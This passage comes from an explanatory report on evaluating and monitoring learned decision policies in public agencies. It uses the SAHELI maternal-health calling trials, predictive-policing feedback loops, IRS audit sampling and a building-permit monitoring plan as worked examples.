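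A trial is harder to justify in the permit case. The people at risk may not yet know that they will live in the building, and no stopping rule can protect them from a defect that appears after the trial ends. The office could exclude the most dangerous types of building and pay for regular inspections of the rest. Inspections would catch some faults before they cause harm, so the evaluator should count those faults as defects in both groups.

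### When the agency cannot randomise

Law or politics may rule out a lottery. If the agency uses a score with a cut-off, the evaluator can compare cases just above it with cases just below, a method called *regression discontinuity*. Suppose the permit office fully reviews every application with a risk score of 70 or more. Of 400 buildings that scored between 68 and 70, 24 (6%) develop serious defects, compared with 16 (4%) of 400 that scored between 70 and 72. But the reviewed buildings scored 2 points higher on average. If each point normally adds half a percentage point of risk, 7% of them would have developed defects without review, so review prevented defects in about 3% of them.

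This works with late outcomes because old scores and decisions stay on file. It requires that nothing else changes at a score of 70 and that nobody can manipulate an application's score to cross the cut-off, as an architect who knows the formula might. The result also applies only near the cut-off. It can help the office decide whether to lower the cut-off to 65, but not whether review is useful for a tower that scores 95.

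Agencies that launch a policy in one district after another can compare changes in results between districts that have started and those that have not. This *difference-in-differences* method assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Managers can easily undermine that assumption by starting with the district that had the worst year, because its results would probably have improved the next year without any new policy.

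Another mistake is to use districts that have already started as the comparison. Suppose district A launches in the first year and survival there rises by 1 point, a gain that grows to 3 points in the second year. District B launches in the second year and gains 1 point. Between the two years, survival rises by 2 points in A and 1 point in B, so a comparison with A makes the policy look harmful in B, although it helped both. The evaluator should compare B only with districts that are still waiting, so some districts must wait until the results arrive. If managers have no strong reason for a particular order, they can draw it by lot with almost no drawback, which makes the launch a stepped-wedge trial.

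## How a health programme in India was evaluated over five years

Researchers have run a series of field trials of SAHELI, the system that chooses which mothers ARMMAN's staff should phone. In the early trials they measured the reward the system was built to maximise, and in the later ones they asked mothers about their health behaviour. Few evaluations of learned policies in other public services have come this close to measuring the intended outcome rather than a proxy.

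ARMMAN's mMitra programme sends recorded health messages of one or two minutes to pregnant women and new mothers. About 90% of the women live below the international poverty line, and roughly 22% drop out within three months, according to *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a project summary by researchers at Harvard, Google DeepMind and ARMMAN. Live calls from health workers can encourage women to keep listening, but staff can make only a limited number each week.

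The project began in 2020 by predicting which women would stop listening. *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes models trained on the call records of more than 300,000 women. The models flagged more women than the staff could phone, and a call would not always help a woman at high risk of dropping out.

### Ranking mothers with a restless bandit

The researchers then turned to a *restless bandit*, a bandit whose options keep changing even when nobody chooses them. Each mother is one option. She is engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and not engaged otherwise. The system earns a reward of 1 for each engaged mother each week. A mother's chance of being engaged next week depends on her state this week and on whether a health worker phones her, so four probabilities describe her behaviour. Staff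 can make at most $K$ calls a week.

Finding the best schedule exactly is impractical, because 7,668 women with two states each have $2^{7668}$ combined states. The mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut in 1988 that scores each option separately. Imagine that the planner receives a subsidy $\lambda$ for every week in which it does not call a woman. Her *Whittle index* is the smallest subsidy that makes not calling as good as calling:

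$$W(s) = \inf\{\lambda : Q_\lambda(s,\text{no call}) = Q_\lambda(s,\text{call})\}$$

Here $s$ is her state and $Q_\lambda$ is the action value when the subsidy is $\lambda$. Each week, the staff phone the $K$ women with the highest indices.

The formula becomes simple if a call does nothing for a woman who is already engaged. Let $c$ be a disengaged woman's chance of returning next week with a call, $p$ her chance without one, and $k$ the chance that an engaged woman stays engaged. Her index while disengaged is

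$$W = \frac{\gamma\,(c-p)}{1-\gamma\,(k-p)}$$

Take two disengaged women and a weekly discount factor of 0.95 (all invented).

| | Asha | Bina |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of returning without a call | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of returning with a call | 80% | 25% |
| Chance of staying engaged | 60% | 90% |
| Whittle index | 0.31 | 0.99 |

A call raises Asha's chance of listening next week by 30 percentage points and Bina's by only 20. But Asha stops and resumes listening whether or not she is called, while Bina is unlikely to resume without a call and will probably keep listening once she does. A policy based only on next week's listening would phone Asha, while one based on the Whittle index, which also counts later weeks, would phone Bina.

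In practice nobody knows these probabilities, and most women's records are short and include few calls or none. In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) grouped 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters with similar listening patterns and pooled the records within each cluster. A second model used registration details such as age, education and income to assign new women to clusters. With two states per cluster, the software needed only 80 index values, which a charity can calculate once and look up every week.

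### Two trials of listening

Mate, Madaan and their co-authors tested this system on 23,003 women for seven weeks from April 2021. They randomly divided the women into three groups. ARMMAN did not initiate calls to one group. In each of the other two, staff phoned about 225 women a week, choosing them by Whittle index in one group and in order of enrolment (round-robin) in the other. The callers did not know which group a woman belonged to. All the women kept receiving the recorded messages and could request a call.

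The researchers counted *engagement drops* by subtracting the number of engaged women each week from the number engaged at the start, then adding up the differences.

| Group | Engagement drops over seven weeks | Reduction compared with no calls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calls | 1,944 | | |
| Round-robin calls | 1,843 | 5.2% | 0.740 |
| Calls chosen by the bandit | 1,322 | 32.0% | 0.044 |

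The bandit prevented 622 drops, or 815 by the swapping method described in the previous section. These are weeks of lost listening, not women who left for good. The 32% reduction is a share of a fairly small decline. Engagement averaged about 3.6 percentage points below its starting level without calls and 2.5 points below it with the bandit's calls, so the calls kept about one more woman in a hundred listening in a typical week.

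For a charity that has already decided to make calls, the relevant comparison is between the bandit and round-robin. The bandit group had 28.3% fewer drops than the round-robin group, with a p-value of 0.098. Mate and colleagues call this significant at the 10% level, but it is not significant at the usual 5% level. They also report that 31.2% of the disengaged women the bandit picked in the first week were engaged by week seven, compared with 13.7% of those round-robin picked. Some of that gap may be because the bandit picked women who were more likely to return anyway.

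The second trial compared two ways of training the model behind the index. In *two-stage learning*, a neural network learns to predict each woman's four probabilities as accurately as possible, and the software then calculates the indices. But a more accurate model can lead to worse choices. Suppose two women have true indices of 0.50 and 0.45, and there is time for one call. Estimates of 0.46 and 0.48 are off by at most 0.04 but send the call to the wrong woman, while estimates of 0.70 and 0.65 are each off by 0.20 but send it to the right one.

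*Decision-focused learning* trains the network on the quality of the choices instead. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) developed it for this problem in a simulation study. The software uses off-policy evaluation to estimate from past records how much listening a calling policy would produce, and then works backwards to see how each weight $w$ in the network affects that estimate:

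$$\frac{d\,\text{OPE}}{dw} = \frac{d\,\text{OPE}}{d\pi}\cdot\frac{d\pi}{dW}\cdot\frac{dW}{dP}\cdot\frac{dP}{dw}$$

Here $P$ stands for the predicted probabilities, $W$ for the Whittle indices, $\pi$ for the calling policy and OPE for the estimated listening.

The researchers randomly assigned 9,000 women to three groups of 3,000. Staff phoned 300 women a week in each of two groups for six weeks, and the third group received no calls. Verma and colleagues report 1,765 engagement drops in the group without calls. The decision-focused model prevented 560 of them, and the two-stage model prevented 181. Their summary gives no margin of error for these counts. If results varied between women as much as in the first trial, the difference of 379 would be about two standard errors, close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

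The size of the benefit in one trial is a poor guide to its size in the other. The bandit in the first trial, which also used two-stage learning, prevented about 0.39 drops per call. In the second trial, the two-stage model prevented 0.10 and the decision-focused model 0.31. Staff in the second trial phoned 10% of each group every week, compared with 3% in the first, so they had to call people who were ranked lower.

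ARMMAN put SAHELI into regular use in April 2022, when the trials had measured mothers' listening but not their health. Verma and colleagues say it has benefited more than 350,000 mothers.

### Why more listening might not mean better health

ARMMAN had some reason to trust the proxy. An earlier randomised trial by Hegde and Doshi found that mothers who received the messages knew more about infant care and had heavier babies. But that trial tested the messages, while SAHELI adds some extra listening among women who already receive them, and the extra minutes may matter less than the first ones.

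High listening rates do not guarantee a change in behaviour either. The Communication Initiative describes an evaluation of a maternal health calling programme in which an average of 65% of subscribers heard more than half the content of their successful calls. The evaluation found no significant improvement in exclusive breastfeeding or in most other health outcomes.

The reward also counts an engaged week the same for every mother. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024) reports that many calls were going to women with low health-risk scores, who had other sources of help and gained little from the programme. In simulations, rewriting the reward by hand to favour high-risk women still left 388 of the 597 with no chance of a call. Inferring the reward from experts' feedback reduced that number to 7. The simulations covered only who gets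 called, so they cannot show whether the mothers' health would improve.

### A first survey of mothers

*Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (Dasgupta, Hegde and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 60,464 women who registered in late 2022. The trial measured the effect on health knowledge and behaviour. Staff phoned about 12,000 women in the intervention arm, and the researchers recorded whom the algorithm would have picked in the control arm so that they could use the subgroup estimator. Between September and November 2023, health workers surveyed high-risk mothers among the women phoned and the women the algorithm would have picked, asking about feeding, supplements and other topics.

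A call increased listening time by an average of 7.4 seconds for each of the next 12 messages, or about 89 seconds in total (95% interval 46 to 133 seconds).

The survey results were much less clear. The main analysis used 218 women whose listening had moved up at least one quartile after the call, and matched each with a similar woman from the control arm, who did not have to have improved. This selection favours the calls, because a woman may start listening more for other reasons, such as getting her own phone, and those reasons may also affect her answers. Even so, the difference in the overall survey score had a p-value of 0.13. The differences were smaller among everyone who answered the survey.

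One question stood out because mothers in the called group gave better answers about how a baby responds when someone smiles or talks to it ($p = 0.002$). Dasgupta and colleagues advised caution about that figure and planned a new trial with a more focused group and revised questions. On a similar question in the new trial, the scores were 72.4% with calls and 69.7% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.41$).

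### The trial of health behaviour

The new trial registered 34,453 women in three cohorts and compared calling women chosen by the decision-focused model with making no calls. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, again identified the women in the control group whom the model would have chosen. Interviewers phoned mothers about three months after their expected delivery date, without knowing who had received a call. In the called group, 701 women answered the questions, as did 850 in the control group.

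The table shows the three results that the researchers emphasise and three others from the same survey.

| Survey result | No calls | Calls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking calcium after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Taking iron after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Gave the baby's birth weight as 2.5 kg or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |
| Knew the baby's birth weight | 99.1% | 99.3% | 1 |
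| Took the recommended iron tablets in pregnancy | 83.6% | 82.7% | 0.78 |
| Heard mMitra messages regularly | 71.3% | 72.8% | 0.66 |

The researchers describe the first three differences as statistically significant, although the iron result is again significant only at the 10% level. They argue that supplements after delivery matter because mothers get little counselling about them at that stage. This could also explain why the calls made no difference during pregnancy, when more than 80% of women already took the recommended tablets.

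The birth-weight question counted an answer as correct only if the baby weighed at least 2.5 kg, the usual limit for low birth weight. A mother who correctly remembered a weight of 2.3 kg would have been marked wrong. The scoring therefore does not support the researchers' interpretation of the result as a sign that mothers had kept track of an important health measure. The question about whether mothers knew the weight showed no difference because nearly everyone knew it.

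If the mothers' answers were accurate, a phone call would have cut the share of low-weight babies from about 23% to 16%. That would be a remarkable effect for a call meant to encourage listening, and an evaluator should want to see it repeated with weights from hospital records before believing it.

### How strong the evidence is

The main tables contain 22 comparisons. If the calls had no effect and the questions were unrelated, there would be about a 30% chance of at least two p-values below 0.05, and a 16% chance of at least one as low as 0.008. None of the p-values is below 0.0023, the threshold under the *Bonferroni correction*, a strict safeguard against such false alarms that divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons.

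Neither the calcium nor the iron result would meet the threshold even if these were treated as the study's only two main outcomes, which would set the threshold at 0.025. The called group scored higher on 15 of the 22 questions, which is mildly encouraging.

These tables also cover only the first two cohorts. The third showed no significant difference, and *Beyond Listenership* reports the combined comparison of all three only in an appendix. Dasgupta and colleagues explain that women in the third cohort already listened more, even without calls, and that the programme repeats its most important messages, so they would learn little from extra listening. This is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. They could test it by checking whether calls helped the less attentive women most within each cohort.

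The calcium result excludes the third cohort and, judging from the published standard errors, is based on roughly 450 women in the called group and 500 in the control group. If the third cohort showed no difference, the combined gap would shrink to about 4 points and would no longer be significant. The 2026 summary repeats the two-cohort figures beside the total of 34,453 women without mentioning that they exclude the third cohort.

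The two groups surveyed were not quite alike. The model picked 4,495 women for calls, but the researchers surveyed only from the 3,469 who answered. The control list kept all 4,495 of its women, including those who would not have answered. The researchers matched women across the groups who had similar Whittle indices, but this may not remove differences in how willing they were to answer the phone.

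This bias probably does not explain the whole calcium result. Suppose that 23% of the surveyed control women would not have answered a health worker's call. If calls had no effect, only about 3% of those women could have been taking calcium, compared with 31% of the others, which is hard to believe. But even a 2-percentage-point difference between women who would and would not have answered would push the p-value above 0.05.

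The trial compared calls with no calls, so it cannot show whether the bandit's choices improved mothers' health more than round-robin calls would have. Dasgupta and colleagues left out a second calling method because earlier trials had already shown that the model was better at increasing listening. That reasoning holds only if the mothers who gain most in listening also gain most in health, and the calls to low-risk women are a reason to doubt this.

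### What a further trial would need

The trials give good evidence that calls chosen by the bandit increase listening, weaker evidence that the bandit chooses better than a simple rota, and only a hint that the calls change what mothers do. None of them tests whether extra listening causes any such change. If a call in the last trial added about as much listening as in the previous one, a minute and a half of recorded messages would have to account for a 6-point rise in calcium use. The conversation with the health worker may have directly caused some of the rise, in which case a surrogate index based on listening would miss part of the benefit.

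A further trial could separate these effects by giving some women a call that only encourages them to listen, and others a call that also advises them on supplements. It should name one main outcome in advance, include women from all three cohorts in the main result, and follow up everyone the staff tried to phone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in calcium use from 24% to 30%, it would need about 860 interviews per group, not many more than the researchers have already done.

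Comparing two ways of choosing whom to call would require a far larger trial. Researchers would have to split the women each method picks into a group that receives calls and a group that doesn't. To detect a 2-point difference between the two methods in how much the calls help, they would need about 15,000 women in each of the four groups. Telephone interviews on that scale are unrealistic for a charity, so the researchers would have to link the call lists to clinic records of birth weight, vaccinations or illness. Those records would also let them report results separately for high-risk women.

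More recent work has returned to earlier measures. Google's *Making every call count* describes a model that predicts when each woman in Kilkari, another health-call programme, is likely to answer the phone. In a pilot with about 17,500 participants in Odisha, the model raised pick-up rates by up to 12% at certain times of day. A woman has to answer before she can listen, so the pick-up rate is one step further from her health than SAHELI's reward.

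## Checking the policy after launch

An agency that keeps retraining its system may replace the policy several times before the first results arrive. Suppose it retrains every quarter and each outcome takes two years to appear. If version 1 makes a decision in January 2028, the result arrives in January 2030, when the agency is using version 9. Each result is then evidence about a policy eight versions old. In the permit case, where a defect can take ten years to appear, the gap can reach 40 versions or more. (The figures in this section are invented unless they come from a named source.)

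Frequent retraining also leaves few cases per version. A permit office with 10,000 applications a year would decide 2,500 under each quarterly version. If the true defect rate were 3%, the observed rates of two equally good versions could differ by nearly one percentage point by chance.

### Three ways to handle changing versions

The simplest remedy is to freeze one version until its results are in. With a year of decisions and a two-year wait, the freeze lasts 12 quarters. If each quarterly retraining would have produced a version that prevented one more defect per quarter than the version before it, the freeze results in 1 + 2 + … + 11 = 66 more defects, or 66 fewer if each retraining would have made the policy worse by the same amount. The agency can't know which until the results arrive. It can compromise by retraining once a year, so that each result is only two versions old and each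 version has 10,000 cases.

A second remedy is to keep the old version running on some cases, chosen by lottery. This separates the effects of the new policy from the effects of other changes. Suppose defects rise from 3% of the 2028 buildings to 4% of the 2030 buildings under the latest version. If the old version's 2030 buildings also reach 4%, something else has changed, such as the materials. If they stay at 3%, the retraining is the likely cause. But with 1,000 cases a year under the old version and 9,000 under the new one, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.1 points either way, so one year of data could not show which explanation is right. The agency must also maintain outdated software, and some applicants get a policy that the agency believes is worse.

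The third remedy is to evaluate the retraining rule instead of any single version. The rule includes the data, the algorithm, the schedule and the checks that a new version must pass. A two-year-old result is still relevant if the rule has not changed, but this means engineers cannot adjust the rule whenever they have a better idea. A single office provides only one run of the rule, and bad luck early in that run can affect every later version. A fair test therefore needs many offices, some that retrain and some that do not. A cheaper test replays old records and gives the system only the results that had arrived by each date. This is possible only if staff recorded when each result arrived.

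Old results can also help to evaluate the current version directly, through off-policy evaluation of version 9 on version 1's records.

The right remedy depends on how long outcomes take to arrive. In the dispatch case, survival results arrive after 30 days, so if the policy is replaced every quarter, about two-thirds of each version's results are in before the next version starts. The permit office would do better to freeze each version for at least a year and let examiners decide a random share of applications the old way.

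### Systems that see only where they look

Retraining is riskier when the system's own choices determine what data it gets. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied software that uses crime records to decide where to send police. In their simplest model, one officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B, and an urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day has two steps:

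1. Draw a ball, put it back, and send the officer to the matching neighbourhood.
2. If the officer finds a crime there, add another ball of the same colour.

The mix of balls represents the software's estimate of where crime happens. If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the mix settles at a random value, and only the starting balls affect how likely each value is. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so the software does not learn that the rates are equal.

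Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ balls in the urn, the chance that the next new ball is for A is

$$\frac{0.10\, n_A}{0.10\, n_A + 0.11\, n_B}$$

More balls for B lead to more visits to B, which lead to more recorded crime there. Ensign and colleagues prove that the share of visits to B approaches 100%, even though A has nearly half the crime.

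If the neighbourhoods start with equal records, it would take hundreds of billions of visits before B received nine in ten. For places this similar, early luck and uneven old records are the greater danger. The loop works faster when crime rates differ more, or when the software discards old data, so that each new record counts for more.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 past incidents. Estimates of drug use implied that the first area should get 56.7% of the visits. In simulations of 1,000 days, where each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, the first area ended up with practically all the visits. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it.

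"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" proposes discarding more of the records from places the police visit often. If officers go to A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, the agency drops 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those in B. On average, this has the same effect as weighting each record by the inverse of its propensity. The simulated urn moved towards the correct split with this filter, and so did PredPol, a commercial policing system, although its predictions still fluctuated a good deal. The filter assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, which is doubtful, and it cannot supply data about a place that nobody visits. Los Angeles police, who had been prominent users of PredPol, stopped using it in 2020.

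Environmental inspectors face the same danger. In *Beyond Ads*, Henderson and colleagues imagine an agency that keeps inspecting factory $i$ and neglects factory $j$, although $j$ pollutes more. They write the neglect as

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{I}\{i \in S_t\} \to 1, \qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{I}\{j \in S_t\} \to 0$$

where $S_t$ is the set of factories inspected in period $t$. They add the condition that $j$ pollutes more than $i$ in infinitely many periods. That condition is too weak, because a factory that was worse one year in a hundred would meet it. The agency also couldn't check it, since it has no measurements from $j$. The definition is more useful for comparing algorithms in a simulation.

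Companies could also create a loop deliberately. Henderson and colleagues suggest that similar firms might pool their money to fight every audit. Many of those audits would then end without a penalty, so the system would stop selecting such firms and receive no new data that could change its estimate.

### What a random holdout costs

A *random holdout* is a share of cases decided by chance. For inspections, chance determines which sites the agency visits, so every site has some probability of a visit and the system keeps receiving data about places it would have ignored. The number of visits needed to estimate a violation rate $p$ within a margin $m$ at 95% confidence is

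$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{m^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.10 \times 0.90}{0.03^2} \approx 384$$

At a violation rate of 10%, about 384 random inspections give a margin of error of 3 percentage points. A margin of 1 point would require about 3,460.

The agency finds fewer violations by inspecting random sites than it would by inspecting suspicious ones. If 30% of targeted inspections find a violation, 384 of them would find about 115, while the same number of random inspections find about 38. The agency misses about 77 violations in order to learn how common violations are and whether its targeting works.

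The required number of inspections hardly depends on how many sites there are, unless there are a few thousand or fewer. A national agency with 10,000 inspections a year would use 4% of them for the holdout, while a small one with 600 would use 64%. The small agency could accept a wider margin or combine several years, if violation rates are fairly stable. Each region or industry that needs a separate estimate requires 384 inspections of its own.

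For permits, the holdout has to randomise the decision itself, either by drawing lots for the track or by letting examiners decide a random share of applications without the system. Its results arrive as late as the others. It would take about 112,000 buildings to estimate a 3% defect rate to within 0.1 percentage points, which equals the council's limit of ten more defective buildings per 10,000.

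### Tax audits that raise revenue and measure evasion

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year, almost line by line, through its National Research Program to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. It separately audits returns that look suspicious. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the IRS to see whether one set of audits could do both jobs.

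Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, has five steps:

1. Train a model on earlier audits to predict how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
2. If desired, audit the returns with the very highest predictions.
3. Convert the predictions into risk scores. A setting called $\alpha$ controls how strongly the scores favour returns with high predictions.
4. Sort the returns into bins with similar scores. Pick a bin at random, with better odds for high-scoring bins, and then pick a return at random within it.
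5. When the audits finish, weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection.

The estimated average underpayment is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{\sum_a w_a}\sum_{a \in K}\frac{w_a r_a}{p_a}$$

where $K$ is the set of audited returns, $r_a$ is the extra tax found on return $a$, and $p_a$ is that return's probability of selection. The survey weight $w_a$ makes the data represent all taxpayers, and the first sum covers every return on offer. A high $\alpha$ brings in more revenue but makes the estimate less precise.

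The researchers tested the method by replaying random audits from 2006 to 2014, with 500 pieces of information per return. Each year, an algorithm chose 600 returns from more than 10,000. Results arrived a year late, so the algorithm made its 2008 choices using only 2006 results, and every method chose at random for the first two years. The replay therefore tested a rule for retraining every year rather than one fixed version of the algorithm.

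| How the method chose returns | Extra tax found | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions, plus 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, more precise setting | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

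Choosing every return at random found $30.9 million less than choosing the returns with the highest predictions, or about $5,700 less per audit. It also meant auditing more honest taxpayers. Adaptive Bin Sampling recovered nearly as much as the best method, and the differences among the last three rows could be due to chance.

Henderson and colleagues call model-based estimates unacceptable for many public uses because they aren't guaranteed to be unbiased. But in a single year, their own method would usually be less accurate. Its typical error, counting both bias and random variation, was about 25%, compared with 19% for model-based estimates when audits followed the highest predictions and 10% when some audits were random. Averaged over seven similar years, the unbiased method's random error would fall to about 9%, while the 16.4% bias from following the highest predictions would remain.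 Increasing the number of audits from 600 to 15,000 a year might also reduce the unbiased method's standard deviation to about 5%.

The replay could not show how taxpayers would respond to a new way of choosing audits. It also treated the results of the research audits as correct, although Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that the audits may miss underpayment by people with high incomes.

The 2021 federal guidelines, issued before the study appeared, gave agencies more discretion over precision than the 2018 guidelines had, but unbiased estimates remained an IRS priority. Henderson and colleagues wrote that the IRS was incorporating this and related research into its audit selection. Their statement does not establish that the IRS adopted Adaptive Bin Sampling, or that the method works as well in live audits as it did in the study.

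### Reward Reports

An agency that changes its policy repeatedly needs a record of what it changed and why. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a document that the system's owner keeps updating, with six parts:

- **System details:** who runs the system, and when.
- **Optimisation intent:** the purpose of the system, what it rewards, what people monitor outside the reward, and known failures.
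- **Institutional interface:** who is affected, and how they can challenge a decision.
- **Implementation:** the reward, data and algorithm in technical detail.
- **Evaluation:** tests before and after launch, and the standards the system must meet.
- **System maintenance:** how often to revise the report, which events require an earlier revision, and a log of changes.

One worked example is an imaginary system that smooths traffic at a motorway exit near Oakland by advising self-driving cars on speed and lanes. It earns rewards for avoiding collisions, holding a target speed and keeping a safe distance. The state transport department and two cities agree to review it every six weeks.

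| Date | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | First report, based on simulation |
| January 2021 | The system starts work on the road |
| February 2021 | Performance is worse than predicted, so engineers lengthen the modelled stretch of road from 500 to 800 metres |
| April 2021 | The system is holding back diesel vehicles; officials start to measure this but change nothing |
| May 2021 | Far fewer diesel vehicles use the exit; officials again change nothing |
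| June 2021 | Residents complain about diesel vehicles in their streets, and officials call an emergency meeting |

The log helped officials trace the complaints to the system, but they had noticed the problem in April and did nothing until residents complained in June. Besides recording problems, an agency needs to decide in advance how bad a measurement must be before someone acts. When outcomes arrive late, the log should also match each one to the version of the policy that made the decision.

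There is little evidence that anyone outside the project uses reward reports. With help from the developers of BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot, Gilbert and colleagues wrote a report on it and found that Meta had not published a retraining schedule. They also wrote one on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, based on its actual history. Lambert teaches the idea to students in *Deep RL Course documentation*, and the project's website, Reward Reports, says that many questions remain about where the idea applies. No public body appears to have published such a report about a system it runs.

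### Legal duties to test and monitor

The US Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to take minimum precautions with "high-impact" AI. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, covers systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. According to the National Law Review, agencies must assess such a system's purpose, benefits, performance and effects before launch and throughout its use. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* adds that pre-launch tests must simulate expected real-world outcomes. Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* lists seven minimum practices, including ongoing monitoring. The memorandum applies to federal agencies, so a city permit office would not have to follow it.

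The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists dispatching emergency services as a high-risk use, which would cover the dispatch case, but does not list building permits. Suppliers of high-risk systems must test them before sale against measures chosen in advance, and collect data on their performance for as long as they are used. If a system keeps learning, the supplier must also limit feedback loops. A public body that uses a high-risk system must monitor it and suspend it if it appears to endanger people's health, safety or rights.

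These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, such as dispatch, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Neither the memorandum nor the Act appears to contain specific rules for outcomes that take years. An agency could monitor processing times and complaints every week and never check whether the buildings were sound. The Act generally requires a system's automatic logs to be kept for at least six months. That is long enough to learn whether a patient survived 30 days, but the permit office would need its 2028 logs until 2042.

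### A monitoring plan for the permit office

Complex air permits from Minnesota's Pollution Control Agency took a median of nearly 600 days, and the agency applied for $780,000 of state money to use AI on parts of the work. According to the Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *Build the Infrastructure Before You Deploy*, before buying anything, the agency had to explain who would be accountable for the tools and what would happen when they were wrong. The Center also recommends a named official for every decision that uses AI, and logs that outlast the project. It offers no data comparing agencies that took these steps with agencies that didn't, but a permit office would need such logs to follow its buildings for 14 years.

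In the plan below, the new policy decides 9,000 of the 10,000 applications each year. Examiners decide the other 1,000, chosen by lottery, without seeing the system's advice.

| When | What the office checks | What triggers a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Every week from January 2028 | Share of applications on the fast track, and how often examiners overrule the system | The fast-track share is more than 10 points above the level in testing |
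| Every January from 2030 to 2033 | Engineers' inspections of 400 newly finished buildings from each group, chosen at random | Serious faults are at least 3 points more common under the new policy |
| January 2034, 2037 and 2042 | Defects within two, five and ten years of completion, for all 2028 applications | The whole 95% interval for the difference is above the council's limit |
| At any time | Reports of immediate danger to life in a fast-tracked building | One report, until engineers rule out the fast track as a cause |

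The first two checks are early warnings. At each later reading, the office should also check whether the faults that engineers found at completion still predict defects, and correct for any buildings that are not yet old enough.

The trigger for the engineers' inspections has to allow for chance. If 3% of buildings in both groups have serious faults, the chance of seeing a gap of 3 percentage points is about 0.6% in any one reading and 2.5% at least once in four readings. A single reading will detect a rise to 8% under the new policy about nine times in ten, but a rise to 6% only about half the time.

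The ten-year reading is not very sensitive either. It would trigger a halt only if defects were about 1.2 percentage points more common under the new policy, or 120 more per 10,000 buildings, although the council allows only ten more. The office could instead stop the policy unless the data showed that it was within the limit. But one city could not collect enough data to show this, so even a safe policy would have to stop. A sensible compromise is to halt on evidence of harm, and to extend the fast track to riskier buildings only on good evidence of safety. The office should also refuse any extension if it has lost track of more than 5% of the buildings in either group.

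A halt returns new applications to the examiners but does not affect buildings that already have permits. By January 2034 the new policy will have decided 54,000 applications. The office therefore needs a list of the buildings each version of the policy sent to the fast track, and money set aside to inspect them.

The chief building officer should be able to halt the system the same day, without the supplier's permission or a council vote, and a deputy should have the same power when the officer is away. Restarting the system should require the council's approval. Neither official's pay or promotion should depend on how quickly the office issues permits. Nobody is likely to hold the post for the whole period from 2028 to 2042, so the office should publish the name of the person who can order a halt and update it whenever that person changes.
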